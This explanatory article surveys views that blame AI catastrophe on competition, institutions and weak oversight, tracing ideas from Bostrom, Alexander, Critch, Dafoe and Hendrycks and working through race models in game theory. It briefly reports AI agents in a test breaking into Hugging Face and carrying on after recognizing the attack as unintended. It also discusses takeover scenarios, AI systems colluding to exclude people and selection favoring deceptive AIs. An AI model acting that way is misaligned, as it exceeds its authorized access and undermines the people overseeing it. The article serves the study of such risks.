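# Views that locate AI catastrophe mainly in coordination and structural failure

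## What does it mean to blame coordination rather than technology for AI catastrophe?

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently leave humanity without a say in its own future, but they disagree about why this would happen. Technical pessimists expect catastrophe mainly because making very capable AI safe may be too hard to do in time. People who hold the coordination-centered view expect engineers to work out how to make AI safe, but fear that companies and governments will cause a disaster anyway through competition, badly run organizations and weak oversight.

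In social science, a coordination failure is a situation in which everyone would prefer a different outcome but nobody can reach it by acting alone. For example, two shopkeepers who would both rather close on Sundays may each stay open for years because the other does. The term is a little too narrow for this view of AI catastrophe, because people who hold it also worry about carelessness inside a single company and about regulators who lack the staff or skill to notice it.

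### What an aligned AI can still do

Much of the argument depends on what "alignment" means. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano deliberately defined it narrowly, saying that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He called this intent alignment in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, and gave the standard example of failure, a system that wants a future full of paperclips while people want to flourish.

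Christiano's definition of alignment covers only motives. He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying to do what her boss wants. If she buys him apples because she mistakenly thinks he prefers them to oranges, she is still aligned. She is also still aligned if she misreads an instruction, misses a harmful side effect because she knows too little about the world, or tries to build an aligned AI and builds an unaligned one by mistake.

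An aligned AI can still take part in a disaster, because it may make a mistake where mistakes do great harm or its user may want something terrible. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, writes in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 percent, seem to him comfortable with causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. This is his impression from talking to hundreds of colleagues, not a survey, but it illustrates why a perfectly obedient system would not protect against such people.

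The most important possibility for the coordination-centered view is that many AI systems could each serve their own user faithfully and, without error or malice, together produce something no user asked for. The computer scientist Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment does not compose, meaning that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He cites an experiment in which Shen and colleagues built organizations out of several AI agents, using models that their developer had trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. The organizations met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. The evidence is modest. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind has shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned beforehand, so some of the ethical shortfall may have come from the agents themselves.

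Other people use "alignment" more broadly. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to honesty, integrity and love for humanity even in unfamiliar situations. An AI with those values might refuse to help with a catastrophe that an obedient one would assist. But this only helps so far. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out that an AI working in a classified facility sees very little of the world and typically cannot tell whether its task is part of a power grab.

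If "misalignment" covers every harmful outcome to which an AI contributed, then blaming an AI catastrophe on anything else is wrong by definition. Großmann warns that the term can turn into a catch-all that people apply after the fact and nobody can test. The coordination-centered view is interesting only if "alignment" keeps its narrow meaning.

### Catastrophe, takeoff and the number of powers

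The catastrophe at issue is existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's control over its future. A cyberattack that shut hospitals across a continent for a month would be appalling but would not qualify, since people would repair the damage and go on running their own affairs. A comfortable life under rulers or machines that nobody could ever remove would qualify. Barak says he would not call such a future good even if everyone in it were materially well off.

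Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years, a fast one days to months. A unipolar world has one dominant actor, whether a state, a company or an AI system, and a multipolar world has several comparably powerful actors equipped with AI. Speed and number can vary independently. Critch sets them out as a table with four cells in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), and then writes extinction stories for both multipolar cells, some slow and some fast. (The processes in his title are ones that carry on whichever companies or machines happen to perform the steps.)

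Coordination failures mainly arise in multipolar worlds, because they require at least two parties. But a unipolar world has institutional dangers too, since a single dominant laboratory could still ignore its own safety staff. The speed of AI takeoff also matters, because governments and companies need time to notice a problem and respond. If takeoff lasted only a few days, they would have to rely on whatever rules they had already agreed on.

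### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019 many analysts sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that these two categories do not cover all the dangers.

An accident, in their scheme, is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits someone. Misuse is harm from a person who uses AI unethically, for instance by spreading deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) to disrupt politics. Both categories focus on the immediate cause of harm, the faulty machine or the bad actor. Structural risk comes from the situation itself, and from how a technology changes the options and fears of the people in it.

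Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways of 1914 as a historical example. Interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilize quickly and completely or hardly at all, and on one prominent reading this pushed governments that were acting largely defensively into a general war. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

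Their AI example is nuclear deterrence, which rests on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state that feared losing its missiles would have a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, even if neither side used it in the fighting.

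They also offer a rough test, which is to ask whether the risk would have been much lower if one person or firm had behaved better, for example if an engineer had been more careful or a criminal less malicious. If the risk would have stayed about the same, because someone else in the same position would have done much the same thing, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

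A single accident can have both technical and structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its brittle vision system, which would make the crash an accident in the technical sense. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that more and better engineers might have helped, but argue that the incentives would still have been there.

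In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger objects to using "accident" for disasters that follow from negligence. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied under the post that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" is the word that removes blame, since it suggests that no particular person or organization did wrong. He has a point, but a structural explanation can still assign responsibility. In the Uber case, market pressure explains why the engineers disabled the brake, but they are still responsible for disabling it.

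### Three separate claims

People who hold the coordination-centered view usually hold three beliefs at once:

1. Alignment is solvable in principle, and probably in practice.
2. Solving it for single systems is not enough, or else developers will skip the solution or apply it badly.
3. The decisive causes of a catastrophe would be competition, organizations and weak oversight.

A person can accept some of these three claims without the others. Großmann agrees that aligned systems can add up to a harmful society, but he rejects the claim that alignment is solvable, arguing that nobody can guarantee how a complex system will behave across open-ended conditions. Someone else could coherently think that alignment is solvable but insufficient, and that the main danger is a dictator or a terrorist with an obedient AI. That person blames malice, and would work on controlling who has access to the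 strongest systems.

The claim about sufficiency contains two predictions. In the first, every AI is aligned and the disaster comes from how they interact. In the second, a workable alignment method exists, but some developer skips it to save time or money, and a misaligned AI does the damage. Technical pessimists fear the same outcome as in the second prediction but explain its cause differently. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI at Berkeley, seems to expect something like the second. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he thinks that safe, aligned AI is possible but that nobody will get it without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk society accepts from nuclear reactors.

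Barak comes close to accepting the full set. He is optimistic that reducing misalignment will take execution and investment rather than new discoveries. If the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, he guesses it will be a "hot mess" of many partial failures, with no single event to blame. He thinks that today's models fail in bounded ways, for example by doing a task too literally, and don't secretly pursue goals of their own, but he says he cannot rule out that this will change.

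### A difference of degree

In 2024, Critch gave about a 35 percent chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability and dies out as a result. He gave a further 50 percent chance that humanity dies out more slowly, by handing over industry after industry to AI until the economy no longer sustains people. He says work on making AI obey helps with the first risk but does not address the second. These numbers are only a personal forecast, but they show how someone can rank the coordination problem first and still think the technical one is more dangerous than almost anything else in the world.

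Pachocki combines a technical concern with largely political remedies. He wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He calls for voluntary slowdowns, shared safety standards and international coordination.

Sometimes the same risk estimates can support blaming either coordination or technology, because the two causes cannot be separated. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, puts the chance of AI takeover at about 7 percent if there is strong political will and heavy investment in safety, and at about 75 percent if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Bad coordination can explain the 68-point gap, but effort matters this much only because alignment is hard. If alignment were trivial, political will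 would be unnecessary, and if it were impossible, no amount of research would lower the risk.

The word "solvable" hides a further ambiguity, which Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, brings out in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He distinguishes three problems:

| System to align | Leike's position in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Today's models | Going well, though "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce |
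| An automated researcher about as good as a human one | In sight, and checkable by human experts because the work is in their own field |
| Superintelligence, far beyond human ability | Unsolved; he hopes that the automated researcher will solve it |

His optimism about current models rests on audits in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a separate AI judges the result. He calls the method very imperfect. Six months after he wrote, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Großmann cites an investigation by the evaluation organization METR, which found that agents had recognized the attack as unintended and carried on. So even the top row of the table is open to doubt. Two people who say that alignment is solvable may mean different rows, and technical pessimists have very little reason to disagree with someone who means only the first.

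### One disaster, described twice

Critch's 2021 post contains a short story that fits both descriptions. Two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. Each sets its system to respond to any perceived attack automatically and with full force. One country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that is not happening, and the resulting war kills everyone.

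This can be described as a technical failure, in which a detector raised a false alarm. The question is then how engineers could have made the detector more reliable. They might have tested it on stranger inputs, or built it to signal when it was unsure. It can also be described as a coordination failure, in which two states distrusted each other so much that they let an alarm trigger annihilation. That description raises the question of why neither state could risk waiting, and what agreement would have let both back away.

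Critch adds a variant to show why the second description should be taken seriously. In it, people launch the weapons, under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. The system sends one team a false report, the team follows its orders, and everyone dies as before. The outcome doesn't change because the standing threat is the same. Critch does not conclude that the engineering is pointless. A less error-prone detector would make this war less likely, and he says one event can be both an "accident" and the result of a structural cause.

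Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a false alarm is 1 percent a year. The chance of at least one in fifty years is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. If engineers halve the yearly rate, the fifty-year chance falls to about 22 percent, which is a large improvement but still far too high. If the two governments instead agree to wait a day before answering any alarm, false alarms remain as frequent, but most are resolved by telephone. However, the engineers can start work immediately without anyone's permission, while the agreement needs the consent of two governments that built these systems because they did not trust each other.

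## Where did the coordination-centered view come from?

Philosophers, bloggers, political scientists and computer scientists each developed part of the coordination-centered view between 2014 and 2025, often without citing one another, and no single paper founded it. The best guide to the earlier work is a list in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where Critch credits about a dozen works with describing dangerous processes that no particular person or machine drives.

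Critch's list shows whose ideas he found close to his own in 2021, which may differ from the ideas he started with. It includes two essays by the blogger Scott Alexander, but the long report Critch wrote with David Krueger a year earlier cites neither. Critch mentions that his own stories reminded colleagues of one of the essays. Some of these writers probably had the same idea independently.

The view combines three lines of thought. Alexander, Critch and later Dan Hendrycks wrote about economic competition. Allan Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot wrote about relations between states. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich used research on industrial accidents to write about organizations that operate dangerous technology.

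### Economies that no longer need people

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, framed the debate in *Superintelligence* (2014). Most of the book concerns a single AI system that gains a lead nobody can overcome, but one chapter covers multipolar outcomes.

Bostrom argues in that chapter that if a machine can do a person's job, competition pushes the wage down toward the cost of running the machine, which may be far less than a person needs to live on. He compares human workers to horses after the arrival of the motor car. People who own land or shares could still become rich, since even a small part of a vastly larger economy would be worth a fortune. But owners can copy digital workers at will, and competition would favor the copies that produce most, whether or not they enjoy anything. In his bleakest case, civilization is extremely productive but nobody is left to benefit from it.

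The idea that competition alone could leave the future without value already existed in 2014. Bostrom did not treat it as the main danger, and he doubted that a balance between several powers would last, since one of them might still win later. He also worried that rivals might skimp on safety to finish first, a risk that he, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman modeled mathematically in *Racing to the precipice*.

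Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, asked what would happen if whole companies stopped needing people. He had already written about destructive competition more generally in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). The 2016 essay grew out of his review of *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about an economy of copied human minds, and he says the philosopher Nick Land "inspired" it.

He begins with a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the firm replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a business-running AI, each time because doing so is profitable. An automated fund buys the shares. Eventually the mother disappears too, and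 the firm makes batteries for trucks that haul raw materials to other automated firms, in an economy that keeps growing but serves nobody.

Alexander then argues against himself. The first companies exist to sell things to people, and the next ones to sell things to those companies, so every chain of customers should lead back to a human being, as should every chain of owners. A closed loop could form only by accident, for example if one firm turned steel into mining robots, another used the robots to dig up steel, and the two traded forever. Alternatively, each firm might serve its customer slightly wrongly, so that a firm a hundred steps from any human buyer did something no buyer wanted.

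Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale AI risks, later described a cause that does not depend on accident. Automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they close deals faster, and competition gradually turns this trade into a closed loop. This answers Alexander's point about customers better than his point about owners. Human owners would presumably still exist, so Critch and Russell must assume that company boards could no longer tell whether their firms were serving people or merely appeasing them.

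Alexander's essay doesn't quite express the coordination-centered view. The companies in his scenario do harm partly because nobody has managed to program human ethics into them, which is an alignment failure. He also didn't expect the scenario to happen, because he thought superintelligence would "explode while still in the lab" before anyone could build an economy around it. Other people took the scenario more seriously, and by 2018 Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger had included it in a classification of AI dangers.

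### Rivalry between states

Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, approached AI through the study of war and diplomacy. In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), he set out questions about unemployment, surveillance, nuclear stability and an AI race in which developers sacrifice safety.

Dafoe's most useful addition was to generalize the argument about the race. Competition can push a developer to cut safety measures because they reduce performance. Dafoe pointed out that anything else people value will suffer in the same way if keeping it reduces performance. For example, a company that lets employees overrule its software may lose to one that doesn't. This example is close to Alexander's battery firm, but Dafoe applied the argument to governments and armies as well.

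Dafoe listed misaligned AI as one catastrophic danger among several, alongside great-power war and permanent totalitarian rule, but he never claimed that alignment would be easy. He and Zwetsloot then published an article on structural risk in 2019. Critch thinks they paid too little attention to feedback, meaning whatever pulls a situation back toward danger after someone tries to fix it.

### Many people and many machines

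Critch came to the subject from technical research. In 2016 he co-wrote a research agenda on getting machine learning systems to serve their operators with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known technical pessimist, and two others. Four years later, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) compared five such agendas, including that one. Four of the five did not directly address AI that serves more than one party.

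Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as people delegating tasks to machines, and they classify cases by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. One person or a group may delegate to one system or to several. Intent alignment belongs to the simplest case, with one person and one system. A company or government can count as one person if it is united enough.

They argue that the simplest case won't last. Suppose a laboratory builds a powerful system that reliably does what the laboratory wants. Outsiders will want a share of control. The founders may disagree about how to use the system, especially if they never discussed it because they didn't expect to succeed. The laboratory can make money by selling copies, and its competitors will try to build their own. Before long, many systems are working for many different people and organizations, and the laboratory's success at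 alignment doesn't determine how those systems will treat one another.

Critch and Krueger cite precedents for both optimism and pessimism about whether people could manage such a world by ordinary political means. The optimistic one is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the threat. The pessimistic one is the First World War, in which generals had not worked out how to fight with the weapons they possessed. Critch and Krueger decline to predict which example is the better guide, and recommend preparing anyway. Critch went much further in his 2024 forecast, which ranked the slow economic route to extinction first.

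Critch and Krueger give an example of how a catastrophe could happen with no single responsible party. One group runs an AI system that lacks a key ability it would need to be dangerous. A second group, working on something else, publishes open-source code that supplies this ability, and the first group's system finds the code and uses it. Each group could have checked its own work carefully and still missed the danger. Critch and Krueger also describe automated corporations that trade among themselves until people have nothing left to bargain with, but they credit Alan Turing, in 1951, with the idea of a machine economy that people cannot stop.

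In December 2020, Dafoe and a group of computer scientists, mostly at the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a research field devoted to cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls alignment a "vertical" problem, because a person gives orders that a machine should carry out. It calls problems "horizontal" when they arise between parties of equal standing, each with its own interests, who need to bargain, make believable promises and trust each other.

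Dafoe and colleagues thought AI research had prepared machines badly for horizontal problems. Its famous successes were in chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Yet there are 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. The researchers also found that 10 to 15 percent of machine learning papers' citations to work on multi-agent situations went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 percent for economics papers. They sorted the studies by keyword, so these figures are rough.

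They acknowledge that the proposal has a drawback. Skill at cooperation can help a group exclude or collude against everyone else, and some of the abilities involved are close to those needed for coercion. Better cooperation among AI systems would be bad for people if the systems cooperated only with one another.

These two projects developed alongside each other. The first draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* dates from August 2019, ten months before Critch and Krueger published their report, which the finished version mentions in a footnote. Dafoe gave Critch and Krueger comments on the report, and he and his co-authors thank Critch in their paper.

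### Why attention shifted, and who resisted

In his 2021 article *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Alexander called the sudden arrival of superintelligence the "classic" scenario and said that concerns had diversified a lot over the previous few years. He was discussing a survey of people who work on AI safety and governance, which covered five scenarios: superintelligence, misuse, two that Christiano had described in 2019, and a war between countries, for which Alexander cited Dafoe. The respondents thought all five were about equally likely.

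The reasons for this shift are harder to establish than the shift itself. Machine learning advanced quickly but fairly steadily, at several companies at once, so a lone project that surprised the world began to look less inevitable. Governments had begun to treat AI as a matter of national power, as China did in its national plan of 2017. Researchers also stopped assuming that only a superhuman mind could be dangerous. Critch and Krueger avoided the concept of superintelligence in their argument because they thought AI might cause extinction before it could match people at everything.

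Some of the new scenarios could not be blamed on people or machines alone. Critch quotes one from the research group AI Impacts, in which a businessman called Bob uses a misaligned system because it is good for his firm. This benefits Bob and the system but harms everyone else ("Bob has a great business, AI gets the future"). It would not have happened if Bob had cared about other people, or if the system had been aligned.

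Yudkowsky was the most prominent person to resist the shift, though he did not think coordination failures were rare. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which is on Critch's list of predecessors, is about how societies get stuck in arrangements that serve people badly. But in *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argued that superintelligent systems would be able to coordinate with one another and leave people out, so having many of them would not help anyone who had failed to align them.

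Many other technical researchers worked on something else. Critch complained in 2021 that almost nobody who thought technically about extinction from AI also thought technically about group behavior. He was pleased that Dafoe was working with DeepMind's specialists in multi-agent systems, but noted that Joel Leibo, a leading specialist there, was not on the company's safety team. Critch also expected readers to object that the problem he described made no sense without a proposed solution. He replied that bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them.

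### Accidents, natural selection and responsibility

The work on organizations is much older than the worry about AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some complex systems will produce accidents however carefully people run them. Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Todd LaPorte studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which operate hazardous technology for long periods with very few disasters. Dietterich proposed in 2019 that AI developers should learn from both. Critch agreed, though he remarked that Dietterich did not himself promote concerns about human extinction.

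In 2023, Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, combined this work with concerns about economic competition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, lists organizational failure as its own category of risk, alongside AI races, malicious use and AI systems that escape control.

The same year, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he applied Darwin's theory to AI. Natural selection needs variation, a way of passing traits on, and differences in how successfully the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many different ones, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that do well. Hendrycks argued that if companies and armies adopt whatever wins, systems that deceive or gather influence may spread even if no developer wanted them to. Alexander had described competition selecting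 among companies, and Hendrycks added that it could also shape the AI systems within them.

The weak point in Hendrycks's argument is that people do some of the selecting, as farmers did when they bred cattle for gentleness. His conclusion follows only if the pressure to win matters more than the preferences of the people who buy and use AI systems.

Critch and Russell's classification appeared in June 2023 and sorts disasters by who is responsible. It works as a chain of questions about the people who created the technology:

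| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is there one unified group that is mainly accountable? | Responsibility is spread too thinly |
| Did the creators expect a major effect on society? | The impact is bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | The impact is worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | They were willfully indifferent |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminals used AI as a weapon; if yes, a state did |

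Every possible disaster fits somewhere in their classification, but Critch and Russell admit that this proves little, since sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover them all. They think the first question is valuable because it reveals a kind of risk that other classifications miss. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though people reversed the damage that time.

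The line is hard to draw in practice. Every company in a runaway automated economy has founders and engineers, and an investigator could accuse each of them of willful indifference. So whether responsibility was spread too thinly depends partly on whether the investigator looks at the whole economy or at one firm.

In the paper, Russell amended his own earlier work. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) had used one person and one machine as a model for humanity and its machines. He and Critch wrote that this picture "is not enough". They cite Bostrom, Zwetsloot and Dafoe, but not Alexander or the 2020 report that Critch wrote with Krueger. The paper became a standard reference outside this small circle, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, includes it among its sources.

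### The papers of 2025

*Gradual Disempowerment*, one of two papers that combined many of these ideas in early 2025, describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time. Jan Kulveit led the paper, and Krueger was one of its six authors. Earlier writers had mostly treated companies and governments separately. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that losses in one area speed up losses in another, because a government that can tax automated firms has less reason to listen to its citizens.

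A month later, Lewis Hammond and several dozen colleagues, including Hughes, Leibo and Kulveit, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The paper develops the program that Dafoe and the DeepMind researchers had begun. It divides the ways groups of AI systems can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and it lists selection pressure, Hendrycks's subject, among the causes.

The work on organizations played a smaller part in both papers. Perrow's and Dietterich's ideas apply most directly to how a laboratory treats its safety staff and what it does after a near miss, and neither paper is mainly about those subjects.

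## How can competition produce a result that no competitor wants?

People can all hate an arrangement, know that everyone else hates it too, and still keep it going for years. Alexander (2014) tries to explain why in *Meditations on Moloch*. The name comes from an Allen Ginsberg poem in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for whatever makes modern life cruel. Alexander thinks that imagining society as a creature with a will makes it easier to notice that it doesn't have one.

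### The lake and the electric shocks

Alexander calls these arrangements multipolar traps. His clearest example is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each owned by a different company and earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste fouls the water and cuts every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so together they wipe out the entire profit. Someone then invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. All the owners install it, and each earns $700.

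One owner, Steve, switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. Others copy him. Once 400 farms have stopped filtering, Steve earns only $600, less than when everyone filtered, and the owners who still filter earn $300. None of them can fix this alone, because turning a filter back on costs its owner $299 a month, however many others are running theirs. Steve proposes a pact to filter. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 until others copy him too.

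*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists five conditions for a failure of this kind: there are several independent actors, each has a choice that harms the others, that choice leaves the actor better off whatever the others do, everyone would do better if all refrained than if none did, and nobody can easily enforce restraint. This is a preliminary working paper by a single consultant, but he takes the conditions from standard game theory, and the lake example meets all of them.

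Another of Alexander's examples is an imagined country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, criticizes one or fails to enforce one. Everyone, including the leaders, hates the system, but each person obeys for fear of being killed by the others.

Alexander treats the two cases as the same problem, but they need different solutions. A citizen who believed that everyone else would stop at noon tomorrow would gladly stop too, so a convincing announcement might be enough to free the country. An announcement would not protect the lake, because an owner who believed that all the others would filter forever would still save $299 by not filtering. The owners need inspections and fines.

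### What the name explains and what it hides

*Notes From Moloch*, a post on the blog Moontower Meta, picks out the general rule in Alexander's essay. Dafoe later applied this rule to AI, arguing that competition wears away anything people value if keeping it reduces performance. Alexander stresses that giving it up brings no lasting advantage, because the other competitors do the same or drop out. Everyone ends up roughly where they started, but without the thing they gave up. The blog adds its own example of a school system that moved the start of term from late August to early August to give pupils longer to prepare for the year-end tests. If every school does the same, none gains an advantage, and families lose their August holidays.

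The idea is strong because it explains bad outcomes without blaming bad people. Alexander argues that a company whose managers aren't especially greedy may still treat people harshly, because a more ruthless rival would otherwise replace it. Similarly, a politician may privately think that prison terms are too long but vote against shortening them, because a single crime by a released prisoner could end the politician's career. Both cases have structural causes by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because a kinder manager or politician would change little.

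Competition does not always end in misery. Alexander asks why people have not already sunk to bare subsistence and gives four reasons: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy the people one competes for, and coordination. He considers only coordination a good reason, but the others matter in practice. The first rats on an island full of food have time to rest, for example, and a company with a comfortable lead can afford a safety team.

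The name "Moloch" makes all traps look equally strong, although the gain from defecting and the amount of slack vary greatly. It also makes it easy to forget that people made each decision, and that some of them may have been content with the result.

### Alexander's way out

Alexander sees a trade-off between traps and tyranny. A ruler who could see and direct everything could abolish the traps but might turn out to be another Stalin, while a society with no central authority would avoid that danger but keep every trap. He treats this as a very hard problem for most of the essay, but concludes that the only lasting solution is a "Gardener", a single power over the entire universe that looks after human values.

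Alexander adds that the whole point of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is that such a Gardener is within reach. Critch says in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that Alexander's essay does not directly mention AI. This is literally wrong, and one version of the essay even opens by naming Bostrom's book, but Critch is right that the link to AI risk is loose. Alexander's traps are mostly things like overfishing, arms races and elections, and he turns to *Superintelligence* for a cure, whereas Critch was looking for a cause of disaster.

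The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *When "yang" goes wrong*, points out how much Alexander is willing to risk, since a Gardener strong enough to stop every rival would also be strong enough to do nearly anything else. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's argument depends on open empirical questions, such as how badly decent behavior does in competition and how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate without a ruler.

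Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *Earth: A Status Report*, which he wrote when asked to comment on Alexander's essay. He argues that large systems tend to rot from within, and that competition with other large systems has so far been the only robust remedy. A world government would have no competitor to replace it when it went wrong. The same objection applies to milder proposals, such as a single international body that oversees all advanced AI.

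### A race between two developers

A numerical example shows when a race between AI developers becomes a trap. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10, and each can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, they get 5 each. If only one rushes, it gets 9 and its careful rival gets 1. Each developer that rushes also adds *p* to the probability of a disaster in which each loses *L*.

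| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own expected result | If *p* = 2%, *L* = 100 | If *p* = 5%, *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rush | Careful | 9 − *pL* | 7 | 4 |
| Careful | Rush | 1 − *pL* | −1 | −4 |
| Rush | Rush | 5 − 2*pL* | 1 | −5 |

Rushing gains a developer 4 and adds *pL* to its expected loss, whether or not its rival also rushes. Rushing is therefore the better choice as long as *pL* is below 4. With a 2 percent risk, both developers rush and each gets 1, although each would have got 5 if both had been careful. With a 5 percent risk, both prefer to be careful, even without a treaty or regulator.

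Developers act on the risk they believe in, which may differ from the true risk. Suppose the true figure is 5 percent but both think it is 2. They rush, and on average each loses 5. In that case they needed better information about the danger more than they needed an agreement. A single developer with a low estimate is also enough to expose everyone to the risk. If one believes the figure is 2 percent and the other believes it is 5, the first rushes. The second stays careful and expects to lose 4, because it estimates that it would lose 5 if it rushed too.

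The coordination problem is hard to separate from the technical one. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard should expect a well-informed, self-interested developer to slow down without outside pressure. Competition is most likely to produce a result no developer wants when the danger is real but each thinks the risk is small enough to take.

*L* also depends on whose losses a developer counts. The Nintil blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander assumes completely selfish people, and that making them 95 percent selfish would change the outcome. This may not work in the lake. If an owner counted every dollar his neighbors lost as 5 cents of his own, he would count his pollution as a loss of about $50, still much less than the $299 he saves. He would have to count each dollar as about 30 cents for polluting to stop being worthwhile. The argument is more persuasive for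 AI, because a disaster that killed everyone would harm billions of people, and a developer who cared about them even a little would face a far larger *L*. But a developer who cares about humanity may also think that humanity will be much worse off if a rival wins, and rush for that reason.

When the risk is high, the game can resemble the country of electric shocks. The two developers' chances of causing a disaster can't simply be added together, since the second cannot cause a catastrophe that the first has already caused. The difference is negligible when each chance is a few percent, but suppose that *p* is 50 percent and *L* is 10. A developer facing a careful rival gets 5 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If the rival rushes, there is already a 50 percent chance of disaster, and rushing as well raises it only to 75 percent. The developer then gets −4 by being careful and −2.5 by rushing.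 So each developer will be careful if it trusts the other to be, and will rush if it doesn't. Here even a modest promise might work if the other side believed it.

### Racing to the precipice

Real developers can choose from many levels of caution, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

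A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with shortcuts. When µ is 10, a team gains 1 point by abandoning all its precautions, while differences in skill can be as large as 10 points. When µ is 0.1, skill differences are at most 0.1 points, so shortcuts almost entirely determine who wins.

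Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices such that no team can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
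2. Winning is worth *s* to it, and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ.
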